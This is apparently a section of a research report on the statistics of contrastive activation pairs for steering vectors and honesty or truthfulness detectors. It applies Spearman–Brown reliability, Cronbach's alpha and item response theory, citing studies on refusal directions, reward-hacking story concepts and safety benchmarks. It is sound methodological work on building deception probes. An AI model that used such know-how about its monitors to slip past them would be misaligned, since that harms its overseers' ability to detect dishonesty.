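Plain cosines have another weakness if the goal is detection. Two directions can have a low cosine because they differ in dimensions where activations hardly vary, and those dimensions have little effect on a detector's scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares truthfulness probes from different domains using a cosine weighted by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test activations:

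$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\ \sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe worked on another domain, while the plain cosine explained 56%. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same texts. Someone building a detector could therefore treat each pair's difference vector as a small detector, score a few hundred other texts with it and with the mean vector of the remaining pairs, and correlate the two sets of scores. The texts would take the place of people, which brings the analysis closer to one with real respondents. But the published comparison used probes built from whole datasets, and the advantage may be smaller for single pairs, which are much noisier.

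### How reliable a direction is

How closely a new set of pairs would reproduce a direction depends only on the average cosine between pairs and the number of pairs. The derivation for pairs follows the classical argument for tests, but it was worked out for this report and does not come from a study of steering vectors.

Suppose two teams each draw $n$ pairs independently from the same large pool. Every difference vector has length 1, and two different pairs have an average cosine of $r$. Each team adds up its vectors to get a direction. The dot product of the two sums has $n^2$ terms, each averaging $r$, so it averages $n^2 r$. The squared length of one team's sum has $n$ terms equal to 1, where a vector meets itself, and $n(n-1)$ terms averaging $r$. Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives the expected cosine between the two directions:

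$$R_n \approx \frac{n^2 r}{n + n(n-1)r} = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The result is approximate because it divides one average by another. The approximation is accurate as long as the lengths of the sums don't vary much. The result is also the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to calculate how a test's reliability grows with the number of items.

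The same steps give the cosine between one team's direction and the direction that unlimited pairs would produce. It is $\sqrt{R_n}$, which is higher than $R_n$ because only one of the two directions is noisy. This table gives $R_n$ for a few cases:

| Average cosine between pairs | 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 100 pairs | 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
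| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Pairs can point in nearly unrelated directions and still average to a reliable one. When the average cosine between pairs is 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees, the directions from two sets of 100 pairs have a cosine of 0.92 with each other. When the average is 0.02, this reliability falls to 0.67, although the direction from 100 pairs still has a cosine of 0.82 with the direction that unlimited pairs would give. A reliability of 0.9 takes 81 pairs at an average cosine of 0.1 and 441 at 0.02.

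Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives an equivalent formula and describes it as the classical argument in vector form. With $n$ examples per class, split into halves, the expected cosine between the two directions is

$$\frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\rho$ is the distance between the class averages divided by the noise in one dimension. Substituting $r = \rho^2/(\rho^2+2d)$ turns this into the Spearman–Brown formula for $n/2$ pairs. Varshney tested it on a refusal direction built from 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. At six layers, the halves agreed at 0.979 to 0.994, and the formula was off by at most 0.0008. The harmful prompts weren't individually paired with harmless ones, so the result confirms the arithmetic of averaging but doesn't test scores for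 single pairs.

### Cronbach's alpha and deleting one pair

Psychologists most often report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which compares the variance of the total score with the variances of the separate items. If the items have nothing in common, the variance of the total is just the sum of theirs, and alpha is 0. For vectors, squared length takes the place of variance:

$$\alpha = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \|d_i\|^2}{\big\|\sum_i d_i\big\|^2}\right)$$

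When all the difference vectors have length 1, this equals the Spearman–Brown formula with the average cosine between them as $r$. A researcher can therefore estimate reliability from the length of the summed vector, without computing each cosine separately.

Statistics programs often print a column called "alpha if item deleted", which gives the alpha of the remaining items after removing each one in turn. If alpha goes up when an item goes, the item was making the test less reliable. This table works through a set of ten pairs in which nine have a cosine of 0.3 with one another and only the tenth changes:

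| The tenth pair | Cosine with the mean of all ten | Item-rest agreement | Alpha with it | Alpha if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the others | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Unrelated to the others | 0.18 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| As good, but with its sides swapped | −0.33 | −0.49 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Deleting a good pair lowers alpha slightly, and deleting either of the other kinds raises it. In a large set, the change is too small to be much use. Removing one unrelated pair from a set of 100 raises alpha only from 0.9766 to 0.9770, but that pair's item-rest agreement is 0, compared with around 0.54 for the other pairs. Item-rest agreement is therefore better for finding individual bad pairs, and alpha is better for describing the whole set.

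Alpha also becomes misleading if a researcher repeatedly deletes the worst pair and recomputes. Even in a set of pure noise, some vectors will agree by chance, and this procedure will keep them. The alpha of the remaining pairs then overstates how well a new set would reproduce the direction.

### Split halves and pairs that aren't independent

A researcher can also measure reliability directly by splitting the pairs into two halves, building a direction from each and taking the cosine $c$ between the two directions. Since $c$ is the reliability with only half the pairs, the full set's reliability is $2c/(1+c)$, the Spearman–Brown formula for doubling a test. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) applies this correction to scores computed from people's writing, and treats reliability as undefined if the halves correlate negatively. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents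 Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applies it to survey results and takes the square root of the corrected reliability as the correlation a noise-free prediction would reach. This square root corresponds to $\sqrt{R_n}$ above.

The agreement between halves depends heavily on how the researcher splits the pairs. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) built sentiment directions from 100 pairs per language in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Each pair had a pleased and an annoyed message about the same topic, and each of the 25 topics had four pairs. They kept all four pairs on a topic in the same half, because otherwise the halves could agree about the topic instead of the sentiment. They also chose the layer using ten topics and measured agreement on the other fifteen.

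With activations from the last token of natively written messages, the halves agreed at 0.74 to 0.87 in English across four models, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa, and only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. For the model that scored 0.10 in Yoruba, a classifier trained at the same layer still labelled 62.5% of held-out messages correctly, so some detection is possible without a reproducible direction. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising that model's agreement to 0.90 would take about 80 times as many pairs.

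Wordings can cause the same trouble as topics. Imagine 500 pairs made from five wordings of an instruction, each applied to 100 questions. Two pairs with the same wording have a cosine of 0.5, and two with different wordings have a cosine of 0.1. Alpha for the set is 0.99. But if another researcher wrote five new wordings, the expected cosine between the two directions would be

$$\frac{500 \times 0.1}{1 + 99 \times 0.5 + 400 \times 0.1} \approx 0.55$$

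The numerator includes only the cosine between different wordings, because the new set shares none of the old ones. Both figures are correct, but alpha estimates the result with more questions under the same five wordings, while 0.55 is the result with new wordings. The second is usually what matters, because an honesty direction shouldn't depend on how one person phrased five instructions.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* makes a similar split by question. It computes a difference vector for each combination of prompt pair and question, so it can average the cosines between vectors that share a question separately from the rest. Fewer than 1% of the comparisons share a question, so they barely affect the overall average. The ratio of the within-question average to the overall average measures how much the direction changes from one question to the next. Across 20 concepts and three models,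 higher ratios went with worse steering (correlation −0.46). Averaging helps less when the ratio is high, because the variation between questions is part of how the model represents the concept. Someone with many pairs per wording could compute the same ratio for wordings.

Reliability also limits how similar two directions can look. If an honesty direction and a politeness direction each have a reliability of 0.6, their expected cosine is only about 0.6 even if the underlying directions are identical. A measured cosine of 0.5 would then suggest near-identity rather than moderate overlap. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the cosine between two directions with each direction's split-half agreement instead of with 1. Cosines can still exceed the limit if the errors in the two directions aren't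 independent. Said and colleagues compared directions from original texts with directions from the same texts translated into English and back, and all 15 cosines exceeded it because the two versions have the same content and therefore related errors.

### Whether agreement predicts steering

The main evidence comes from *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and a master's thesis that extends it, Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). (This is not the Braun who wrote the acquiescence study.) Both use 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set is about one behaviour, such as preferring $10 now to $100 next week. Braun made 250 pairs for each set. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the answer that matches the behaviour and the other ends with the other answer. The activations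 came from layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

Braun then added each set's mean difference vector to the model's activations on 500 new questions and measured how far this shifted the model toward the matching answer. Sets whose difference vectors aligned more closely with their mean had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering shifted the model the wrong way. In the six sets that steered worst, many difference vectors were nearly perpendicular to the mean. Each cosine compared a pair's difference vector with a mean that included it, but with 250 pairs this has little effect.

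The vector lengths show the same pattern. In the sets that steered best, a typical difference vector was about twice as long as the mean vector, and in the worst it was more than four times as long, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If all the vectors in a set had the same length, those ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 0.25 and 0.06.

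Separation along the direction also predicted steering. To measure it, Braun projected every positive and negative activation onto the line between the two class averages and computed

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projected values on each side. This differs from agreement in a way that matters for detection. The topic mostly cancels within a pair, so pairs can agree closely even if topic has a large effect on the activations. A detector scores one text at a time with no partner to subtract, so it has to cope with the variation that $d'$ includes.

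$d'$ is inflated when a researcher computes it on the activations that built the direction, as is the cosine with the whole mean. For pure noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, 250 pairs would give a $d'$ of about 5.7. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer dimensions, so the inflation should be much smaller, but it is safer to project each pair onto a direction built from the other pairs.

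These results cover a single model and compare sets with one another, so they don't show that deleting low-agreement pairs makes a set steer better. A set might have low agreement because its behaviour has several parts, or because the model has no single direction for it, and deleting those pairs would solve neither problem. Braun also points out that the relationship is only a correlation, and that a clear linear representation in the model could cause both high agreement and good steering.

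*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal et al., 2026) used $d'$ to choose the steering layer in three newer models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of five behaviours, a full search took 110 runs (22 layers at five strengths each). Trying only the three layers with the highest $d'$ took 15 runs and achieved a median of 97% of the best possible improvement on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended responses, it achieved 90 to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the activations.

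The same team also tried to use each response's position on the line to tell whether steering had worked on it. On multiple-choice questions, this was nearly perfect for the three behaviours with high $d'$ and close to chance for the other two. On open-ended responses, the results varied widely between behaviours and models. The test used the model's outputs rather than the pairs that built the direction, but it is a reason for caution about pair scores too, because a measure that works well for a whole set can be poor at judging one example.

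### How many pairs are enough

Braun's thesis also measured how many pairs each direction needed to stabilize. Braun built a reference direction from 500 pairs, drew smaller subsets from those same 500, and measured the cosine between each subset's direction and the reference. For most of the 36 sets, the cosine passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Sets that steered well reached these values with fewer pairs, as the formula implies, because their pairs agreed more closely.

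These figures look better than reliability would, because the reference contains the subset. For $m$ pairs drawn from a reference set of $N$, the expected cosine is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m\,(1+(N-1)r)}{N\,(1+(m-1)r)}}$$

With $r = 0$ this is $\sqrt{m/N}$, so 150 unrelated pairs would still have a cosine of 0.55 with a reference built from 500. A cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies an average cosine between pairs of about 0.04, and two separate sets of 150 such pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.86 with each other. Likewise, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs implies about 0.76 between two separate sets of 100. Braun's default of 250 pairs is still reasonable for most of these behaviours, but 150 gives a less stable direction than it appears to from the curves.

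Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, ran a cleaner test, with directions built from separate sets of stories. They had language models write stories for 1,036 concepts, each with an opposite, such as real pursuit of a goal and reward hacking (getting credit without doing the task). The two stories in a pair start from a shared setup, and each concept has 1,000 pairs across five languages and ten genres. The cosine is between directions from separate sets, and the AUC is for telling a concept's stories from its opposite's on held-out stories. Both are medians, and the ranges cover three models:

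| Stories per side | Cosine between two directions | AUC on held-out stories |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.81–0.93 |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.985–0.997 |

The Spearman–Brown formula fits these results well. From the cosines at eight stories, it predicts 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, the same range that Scherbakov and colleagues measured. For 500 stories it predicts about 0.98, but the cosines between two halves of the full 1,000 were higher, at 0.994 to 0.995. This could happen if each half had the same mix of languages and genres, because balanced halves differ less than random ones.

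With eight stories, the directions were still unstable, and two directions for the same concept had a cosine below 0.5, but each already separated most held-out stories. A detector for similar texts therefore needs fewer stories than a direction that will be interpreted or compared with another.

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, studied steering effects rather than the stability of the direction. They built vectors for Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from sets of multiple-choice questions, and found that adding pairs beyond about 80 to 100 helped little. Vectors built from 160 pairs steered almost identically to vectors built from 800.

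Very small sets also damaged the model's other abilities. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, steering with a vector from one pair cut the 70-billion-parameter model's score by 60%. With three pairs the loss was 17%, and with five or more it stayed between 7 and 14%. This is probably because the unrelated content of individual pairs doesn't average out when there are so few.

The formula may explain why the benefits flatten so early. If steering works in proportion to the vector's cosine with the direction from unlimited pairs, its effect is proportional to $\sqrt{R_n}$. With an average cosine of 0.1, going from 80 pairs to 160 raises $\sqrt{R_n}$ only from 0.95 to 0.97. With an average cosine of 0.02, it rises from 0.79 to 0.88, so 80 pairs isn't a safe rule for every trait. A researcher can estimate the average cosine from about the first 50 pairs and use the formula to decide how many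 more to write.

### Faults that every pair shares

All these scores measure how much the pairs have in common, so a fault shared by every pair raises the scores.

Suppose each difference vector is the sum of the trait $t$, a contamination $c$ that is the same in every pair, and noise that differs from pair to pair, all at right angles to one another. Let $t$ have a squared length of 1 and the noise a squared length of 9. Without contamination, the average cosine between pairs is $1/10$, and 50 pairs give a reliability of 0.85. Now add a contamination with a squared length of 3, perhaps because every honest answer is longer than its dishonest partner. The average cosine rises to $4/13$, or 0.31, and reliability to 0.96, but the cosine between the direction and the trait falls from 0.92 to 0.49.

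Screening can make this worse. If the researcher adds one clean pair, whose answers are equal in length, to the contaminated set, its item-rest agreement is about 0.15, while the contaminated pairs score about 0.54. A rule that deletes the lowest-scoring pair would remove the only clean one.

Said and colleagues built a direction for sentence length by contrasting their longer pairs with their shorter ones, and compared it with the sentiment direction at each layer. In one model, agreement between the halves of the Yoruba set peaked at 0.943, which would normally count as excellent. But at that layer the sentiment direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with the length direction, so although it was highly reproducible, it had almost nothing to do with sentiment. Said and colleagues therefore rejected any layer where the absolute cosine reached 0.15. Such a check only covers faults that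 someone has thought to measure, and the pairs also need to be compared with directions for rival traits.

Shared speakers had a similar effect in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion directions in a speech model. When all the directions came from the same ten speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions was due to the voices. Using different speakers for each half removed that part. The similarity between the two halves' angry directions was then 0.65, barely above the 0.60 between angry and surprise. The equivalent for text is to use different writers, templates or generating models for each half, so that a fault from one source can't raise the agreement between the halves.

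In Braun's comparison of prompt types, pairs that agreed more closely did not produce better steering vectors. Besides appending answers, Braun built directions by putting an instruction for or against the behaviour before each question. Ten instruction pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the full direction in most of the 36 sets, whereas pairs with appended answers took about 150. The instruction vectors may have steered no better partly because Braun tested every vector on questions in the appended-answer format, which could have favoured vectors built the same way. But pairs that share instructions also share any other effects those instructions have on the model, which raises their agreement whether or not it helps with steering.

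## Fitting item response models to pairs

Agreement between difference vectors shows how alike the pairs are inside one language model. Psychologists usually also want to know whether an item separates people who have a lot of a trait from people who have little, and their main tool for this is item response theory (IRT). An IRT model takes a table of answers, with a row for each respondent and a column for each item, and estimates each respondent's trait level and a few numbers that describe each item. Tests of people often produce thousands of rows, but running a set of contrastive pairs through one language model produces only one, so the researcher first has to find more respondents.

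### Who can answer the pairs

Other language models are the obvious candidates for respondents, because benchmark researchers already treat them as test takers. If 80 models answer a set of honesty pairs, the latent trait is whatever makes some of them choose honest answers more often than others. The model the researcher wants to steer may not represent honesty in terms of that trait. The analysis also has to rely on answers, since activations from different models don't share coordinates.

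If every model answers a pair honestly, the responses don't vary, so the item response model can't give a useful estimate for that pair, even if its difference vector is excellent. Safety questions often have this problem. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four datasets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a collection of safety benchmarks. On three of them, models passed 92 to 94% of the items on average.

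Models are also related to one another. Those from one developer often share training data and methods, so their answers aren't independent. A standard formula for clustered samples gives a rough idea of the loss. If $N$ models come in families of $m$, and two members of a family correlate at $\rho$, they are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent respondents. With ten developers, eight models from each and a correlation of 0.5, 80 models are worth about 18. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations for finding bad benchmark questions.

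Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, could also serve as respondents. The measured trait would then be whatever training changed. Over a full training run nearly everything improves at once, so a pair about grammar could correlate with the honesty pairs as strongly as the honesty pairs correlate with each other. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly identical. A short run that trains a model to lie would give more useful checkpoints, especially alongside a run of the same length that trains something unrelated.

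Finally, a single model can answer in the role of many different characters, each described in the prompt. The trait is then the honesty of the character being portrayed. This approach suits steering vectors best, because every answer comes from the model the researcher intends to steer. It also takes little compute, and the researcher can choose how much the characters vary. Its weakness is that the answers depend on the model's stereotypes about which traits go together.

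### 272 students in one model

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* shows how much a single model's answers can vary. The researchers started with 272 Taiwanese university students' answers to seven questionnaires on traits such as empathy, loneliness and extraversion. They put a student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and had the model answer the other six as that student would. Repeating this for every student produced a 272-row table for each of 14 Llama and Qwen models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers didn't fit an IRT model, but their tables have the right shape for one.

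The larger models exaggerated the correlations between scales. In the instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, these correlations followed the human pattern closely ($r = 0.81$), but with a slope of 1.53, where 1 would mean no exaggeration. Some of this could reflect noise in the students' answers, which weakens the human correlations. Correcting for this noise still left slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 for models with at least 7 billion parameters. Scales that were unrelated among the students also tended to correlate slightly in the models' answers, typically at about 0.10.

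Both distortions would make an IRT model rate off-construct pairs too highly. If a language model's honest characters are also nearly always polite, a pair about politeness will separate honest characters from dishonest ones and look like a good honesty item.

Assigning the traits independently partly solves this problem. The same study tried 243 invented profiles that varied five broad personality traits separately, so that extraverted profiles were no more agreeable than introverted ones. A linear readout of one model's activations recovered the assigned levels with an average correlation of 0.996. Independent assignment removes correlations between traits from the prompts, but the model's own associations can still affect its answers.

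The study also gives a reason not to substitute answers for activations, because a model's answers can have a clear trait structure that hardly appears in its contrastive directions. For each scale, the researchers built a contrastive direction between profiles with the highest possible answers and profiles with the lowest. In the instruction-trained Qwen model, the similarities among these directions matched the human correlations fairly well, at 0.66. In the version without instruction training, the match was only 0.13, although its answers exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28.

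Other researchers have tested questionnaires on simulated people, as in *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025). The main difficulty is that simulated people differ too little from one another. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites an argument that prompts naming a single attribute produce only a few generic personas. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) describes two earlier comparisons with human data. On algebra questions, the models' ability levels varied less than people's. On a social and emotional scale, new items appeared to separate simulated respondents far more sharply than human ones, and the items' difficulties were nearly identical.

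*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that a lack of spread among simulated respondents makes difficulty estimates unreliable, especially for easy items that nearly all of them get right. Long profiles that cover the whole range of the trait, including its middle, should help more than many variations on "you are an honest person". The mismatch between simulated respondents and people doesn't matter in itself here, because the aim is to learn about a model.

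### What counts as an answer

IRT needs a number for each combination of respondent and pair. Braun's multiple-choice pairs make this easy, because each question comes with two answers to choose between. The simplest response is 1 if the respondent gives the positive answer a higher probability than the negative one, and 0 otherwise. The alternative is to keep the size of the gap. For respondent $p$ and pair $i$, the margin is

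$$m_{pi} = \log P_p(y_i^+ \mid x_i) - \log P_p(y_i^- \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the question and $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the two answers.

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers usually have lower probabilities. A margin between a two-sentence confession and "Not me" would mostly reflect length. Averaging over tokens reduces this problem, but matching the answers' lengths is better. This method is poorly suited to pairs that use the same text under two instructions, because they don't offer a choice of answers.

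### Difficulty and discrimination

The simplest IRT model is the one Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives the probability that respondent $p$ prefers the positive side of pair $i$ as

$$P(x_{pi}=1) = \sigma(\theta_p - b_i)$$

Here $\theta_p$ is the respondent's trait level, usually scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across respondents. The pair's difficulty, $b_i$, is the trait level at which a respondent is equally likely to choose either side. Only very honest respondents are likely to choose the honest answer in a difficult honesty pair. Admitting to a typo might have a difficulty of −2, and admitting to a mistake that could get someone fired might have a difficulty of 2.

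The Rasch model assumes that all pairs separate respondents equally sharply. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, drops that assumption by giving each pair a discrimination, $a_i$:

$$P(x_{pi}=1) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_p - b_i)\big)$$

A high discrimination means that the probability rises steeply around the pair's difficulty. At zero, the pair is unrelated to the trait. A negative discrimination means that respondents with more of the trait are less likely to choose the positive side, which is what a pair with swapped labels would produce. This table shows four invented pairs:

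| Pair | Discrimination | Difficulty | Probability at trait level −1 | Probability at trait level 1 | Peak information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Sharp but difficult | 1.5 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Reversed | −0.8 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The last column measures how much an answer narrows down the respondent's trait level. The information that a pair gives at level $\theta$ is

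$$I_i(\theta) = a_i^2\,P_i(\theta)\,\big(1-P_i(\theta)\big)$$

A pair's information is highest, at $a_i^2/4$, where the probability is one half. The standard error of a respondent's trait estimate is one over the square root of the total information from all pairs. Twenty separately written pairs with the same parameters as the sharp pair would give a standard error of about 0.30 for an average respondent.

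Squaring the discrimination removes its sign, so the reversed pair has more than twice the peak information of the weak but sound one. A researcher who kept the most informative pairs would keep the reversed pair and drop the sound one. A reversed pair does tell us about a respondent if we reverse its scoring, but a difference in means doesn't make that correction. The researcher therefore has to check the sign of each pair's discrimination before comparing the pairs' information.

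The sign of an item's discrimination depends on a convention, because reversing the trait scale and the sign of every discrimination leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Software normally chooses the orientation in which most items have positive discriminations, so if most of the pairs were reversed, the sound ones would get negative discriminations. Personas help because the researcher knows which characters the prompt describes as honest and can orient the scale to match.

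Low information isn't enough reason to drop a pair from a direction, although it is a reason to drop a question from a short test. For a respondent at trait level 3, the sharp pair has a probability of 0.99 and gives information of only 0.02. A pair about refusing to help build a bomb might be almost useless for comparing current models, because all of them refuse, but still produce a clear difference vector in each one.

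### Keeping the margins

Turning a margin into 0 or 1 treats a barely detectable preference and an overwhelming one as the same answer, which wastes a lot of evidence when there are few respondents. *Tracing Psychometric Inference* gives an idea of how much can be lost. Rounding its continuous predictions of the answers to whole numbers reduced the average slope against the human correlations from 1.60 to 0.71 across nine models.

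The usual model for continuous answers is a factor model:

$$m_{pi} = \mu_i + \lambda_i\theta_p + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

The average margin for the pair is $\mu_i$, and $\varepsilon_{pi}$ is the part of the margin that the trait doesn't explain. The loading, $\lambda_i$, is how much the margin grows when the trait rises by one standard deviation. A negative loading, like a negative discrimination, suggests a reversed pair.

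The two models are closely connected. Suppose $\varepsilon_{pi}$ follows a logistic distribution with scale $s_i$, and the researcher records only whether the margin is above zero. The probability of a 1 is then $\sigma\big((\mu_i + \lambda_i\theta_p)/s_i\big)$, which is a 2PL with

$$a_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{s_i}, \qquad b_i = -\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i}$$

The factor model is the better choice for most sets of pairs because it uses the margins directly. The 2PL is still worth knowing because most of the evidence from benchmarks is based on answers scored as right or wrong.

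### Template clones and answer words

Perrett and Kanopka (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, list three assumptions behind the 2PL. The probability of a positive answer must always rise with the trait, a single trait must explain the answers, and the answers must be locally independent. Local independence means that, among respondents with the same trait level, the answer to one item does not help predict the answer to another.

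Pairs from a shared template break the last assumption. For example, five pairs might differ only in the names they use, and each have a discrimination of 1.5. If each respondent answers all five the same way, the last four answers add no information. But a 2PL model counts all five as independent evidence, so it gives a standard error of 0.60 where information peaks instead of the correct 1.33.

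Pairs cloned from one template also distort the estimated trait. Their answers agree for reasons specific to the template, but the 2PL has only one trait to explain that agreement. The estimate therefore shifts toward whatever the clones share, their discriminations rise, and pairs with original wording look weak. A researcher can check for this by subtracting each predicted answer from the actual one and correlating the residuals between pairs. Groups with highly correlated residuals are probably clones, and the simplest remedy is to average their margins and treat each group as one item.

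Answer words can link pairs in the same way. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their method extends the Rasch model by placing models and questions on a two-dimensional map, where a model is more likely to answer nearby questions correctly than expected from its overall score. The 250 questions of one navigation task formed two separate groups on the map, one with the 145 questions whose answer was "No" and the other with the 105 whose answer was "Yes".

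Such habits can strongly affect comparisons between models. Two of the models differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but they moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions, when Luo and colleagues left out the estimated effect of answer categories. In a separate test with 18 models and four benchmarks, questions grouped by answer more strongly when the researchers compared the probabilities of option letters than when they compared the full text of the options.

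Counterbalancing "yes" and "no" protects the total score from a respondent's tendency to say "yes", but it doesn't protect an IRT model. If respondents differ more in how readily they say "yes" than in how honest they are, the fitted trait will be a tendency to say "yes". Half the pairs will then have positive discriminations and half negative ones. The negative pairs will all share an answer word, which is how a researcher can tell this pattern from one caused by swapped labels. The researcher can correct each respondent's margins in the same way as difference vectors, by estimating the answer word's effect from the gap between "yes" pairs and "no" pairs and removing it.

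### Pairs that work differently for different groups

An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if respondents from two groups answer it differently even though they have the same trait level. A difference between the groups' average scores doesn't by itself show DIF, because one group may have more of the trait.

Stewart and colleagues ran a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, using 398 items and 81 models. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability, then used the Mantel–Haenszel test to check each item for a difference between the developers within the same band. They set the threshold for flagging an item by simulating 5,000 tables of answers in which the developer had no effect. The test flagged 13 items.

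Most of the flags seem to have come from the score used for matching. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends largely on whether it memorised them, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately within each kind of request, only one flag remained. A researcher should check how many traits a set measures before deciding that individual items are faulty. The developers' models may still behave differently, because the narrower scores include the items being tested and could hide a real difference.

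A gap in overall scores between groups does not imply DIF. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507, but the test flagged no items for DIF between the two groups.

For contrastive pairs, the most useful groups to compare are formats. A pair might work when the model chooses between the letters A and B but not when it chooses between written answers. A persona can answer the same pair in both formats without remembering its first answer, so it can be compared with itself. Psychologists have to match different people because people remember a test they have already taken. If changing the format shifts every pair's margin by about the same amount, the shift isn't a problem with any particular pair. But if one pair drops from 80% positive answers to 40% while the rest barely change, it probably depends on the format more than on the trait.

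### How many respondents are enough

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest IRT study of safety benchmarks so far, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They gave 192 models the questions from eight benchmarks and fitted a 2PL to each benchmark. The discrimination estimates were unstable even with this many respondents. If every stronger model passes a question and every weaker one fails it, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite, which happens by chance when there are few respondents.

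To measure the instability, the researchers split the models into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each. They took the 25 questions with the highest discriminations in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, only 28% and 38% remained. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates toward plausible values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%. A 2PL fitted to pairs with a couple of hundred respondents should therefore include priors too.

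But their prior for discrimination was log-normal, which rules out negative values. That is reasonable when the benchmarks' scoring rules already determine which answer counts as safe. In a search for reversed pairs, it would hide them, because their estimated discrimination would be near zero rather than negative. A normal prior with a mean of about 1 stabilizes the estimates and still allows negative values.

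A Rasch model needs less data, but it can't give a reversed pair a negative discrimination, so such a pair would show up only as a poor fit.

### What these methods have found on benchmarks

Truong and colleagues showed why negative correlations are a warning sign. They started from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. If the total contains everything that the answers can tell us about ability, then a single trait underlies the answers and the Rasch model describes them. Among respondents with the same trait level, the answers to two questions $j$ and $k$ are independent, so any correlation between them must come from differences in the trait:

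$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(P_j(\theta), P_k(\theta)\big) \ge 0$$

The covariance can't be negative because both probabilities rise with $\theta$, and two rising functions of the same variable never have a negative covariance. This step also holds for a 2PL with positive discriminations, and therefore for any set of correctly labelled pairs that measure one trait. A reversed pair's probability falls as the trait rises, so it can't correlate positively with the sound pairs. The argument applies to answers across respondents, not to the cosines between difference vectors.

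It also fails when the questions measure more than one trait. Two good questions can then correlate negatively, for example if one rewards caution, the other rewards speed, and cautious respondents tend to be slow.

Truong and colleagues got their best result by ranking a benchmark's questions by their average correlation with the others and having experts review the 50 most suspicious. Of the flagged questions, 84% had real flaws. By comparison, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of the 997 questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as invalid, so 50 questions picked at random would include only four or five of those. The new review found 16 more invalid questions. No single statistic caught every invalid question, and detection improved as the researchers added models and developers.

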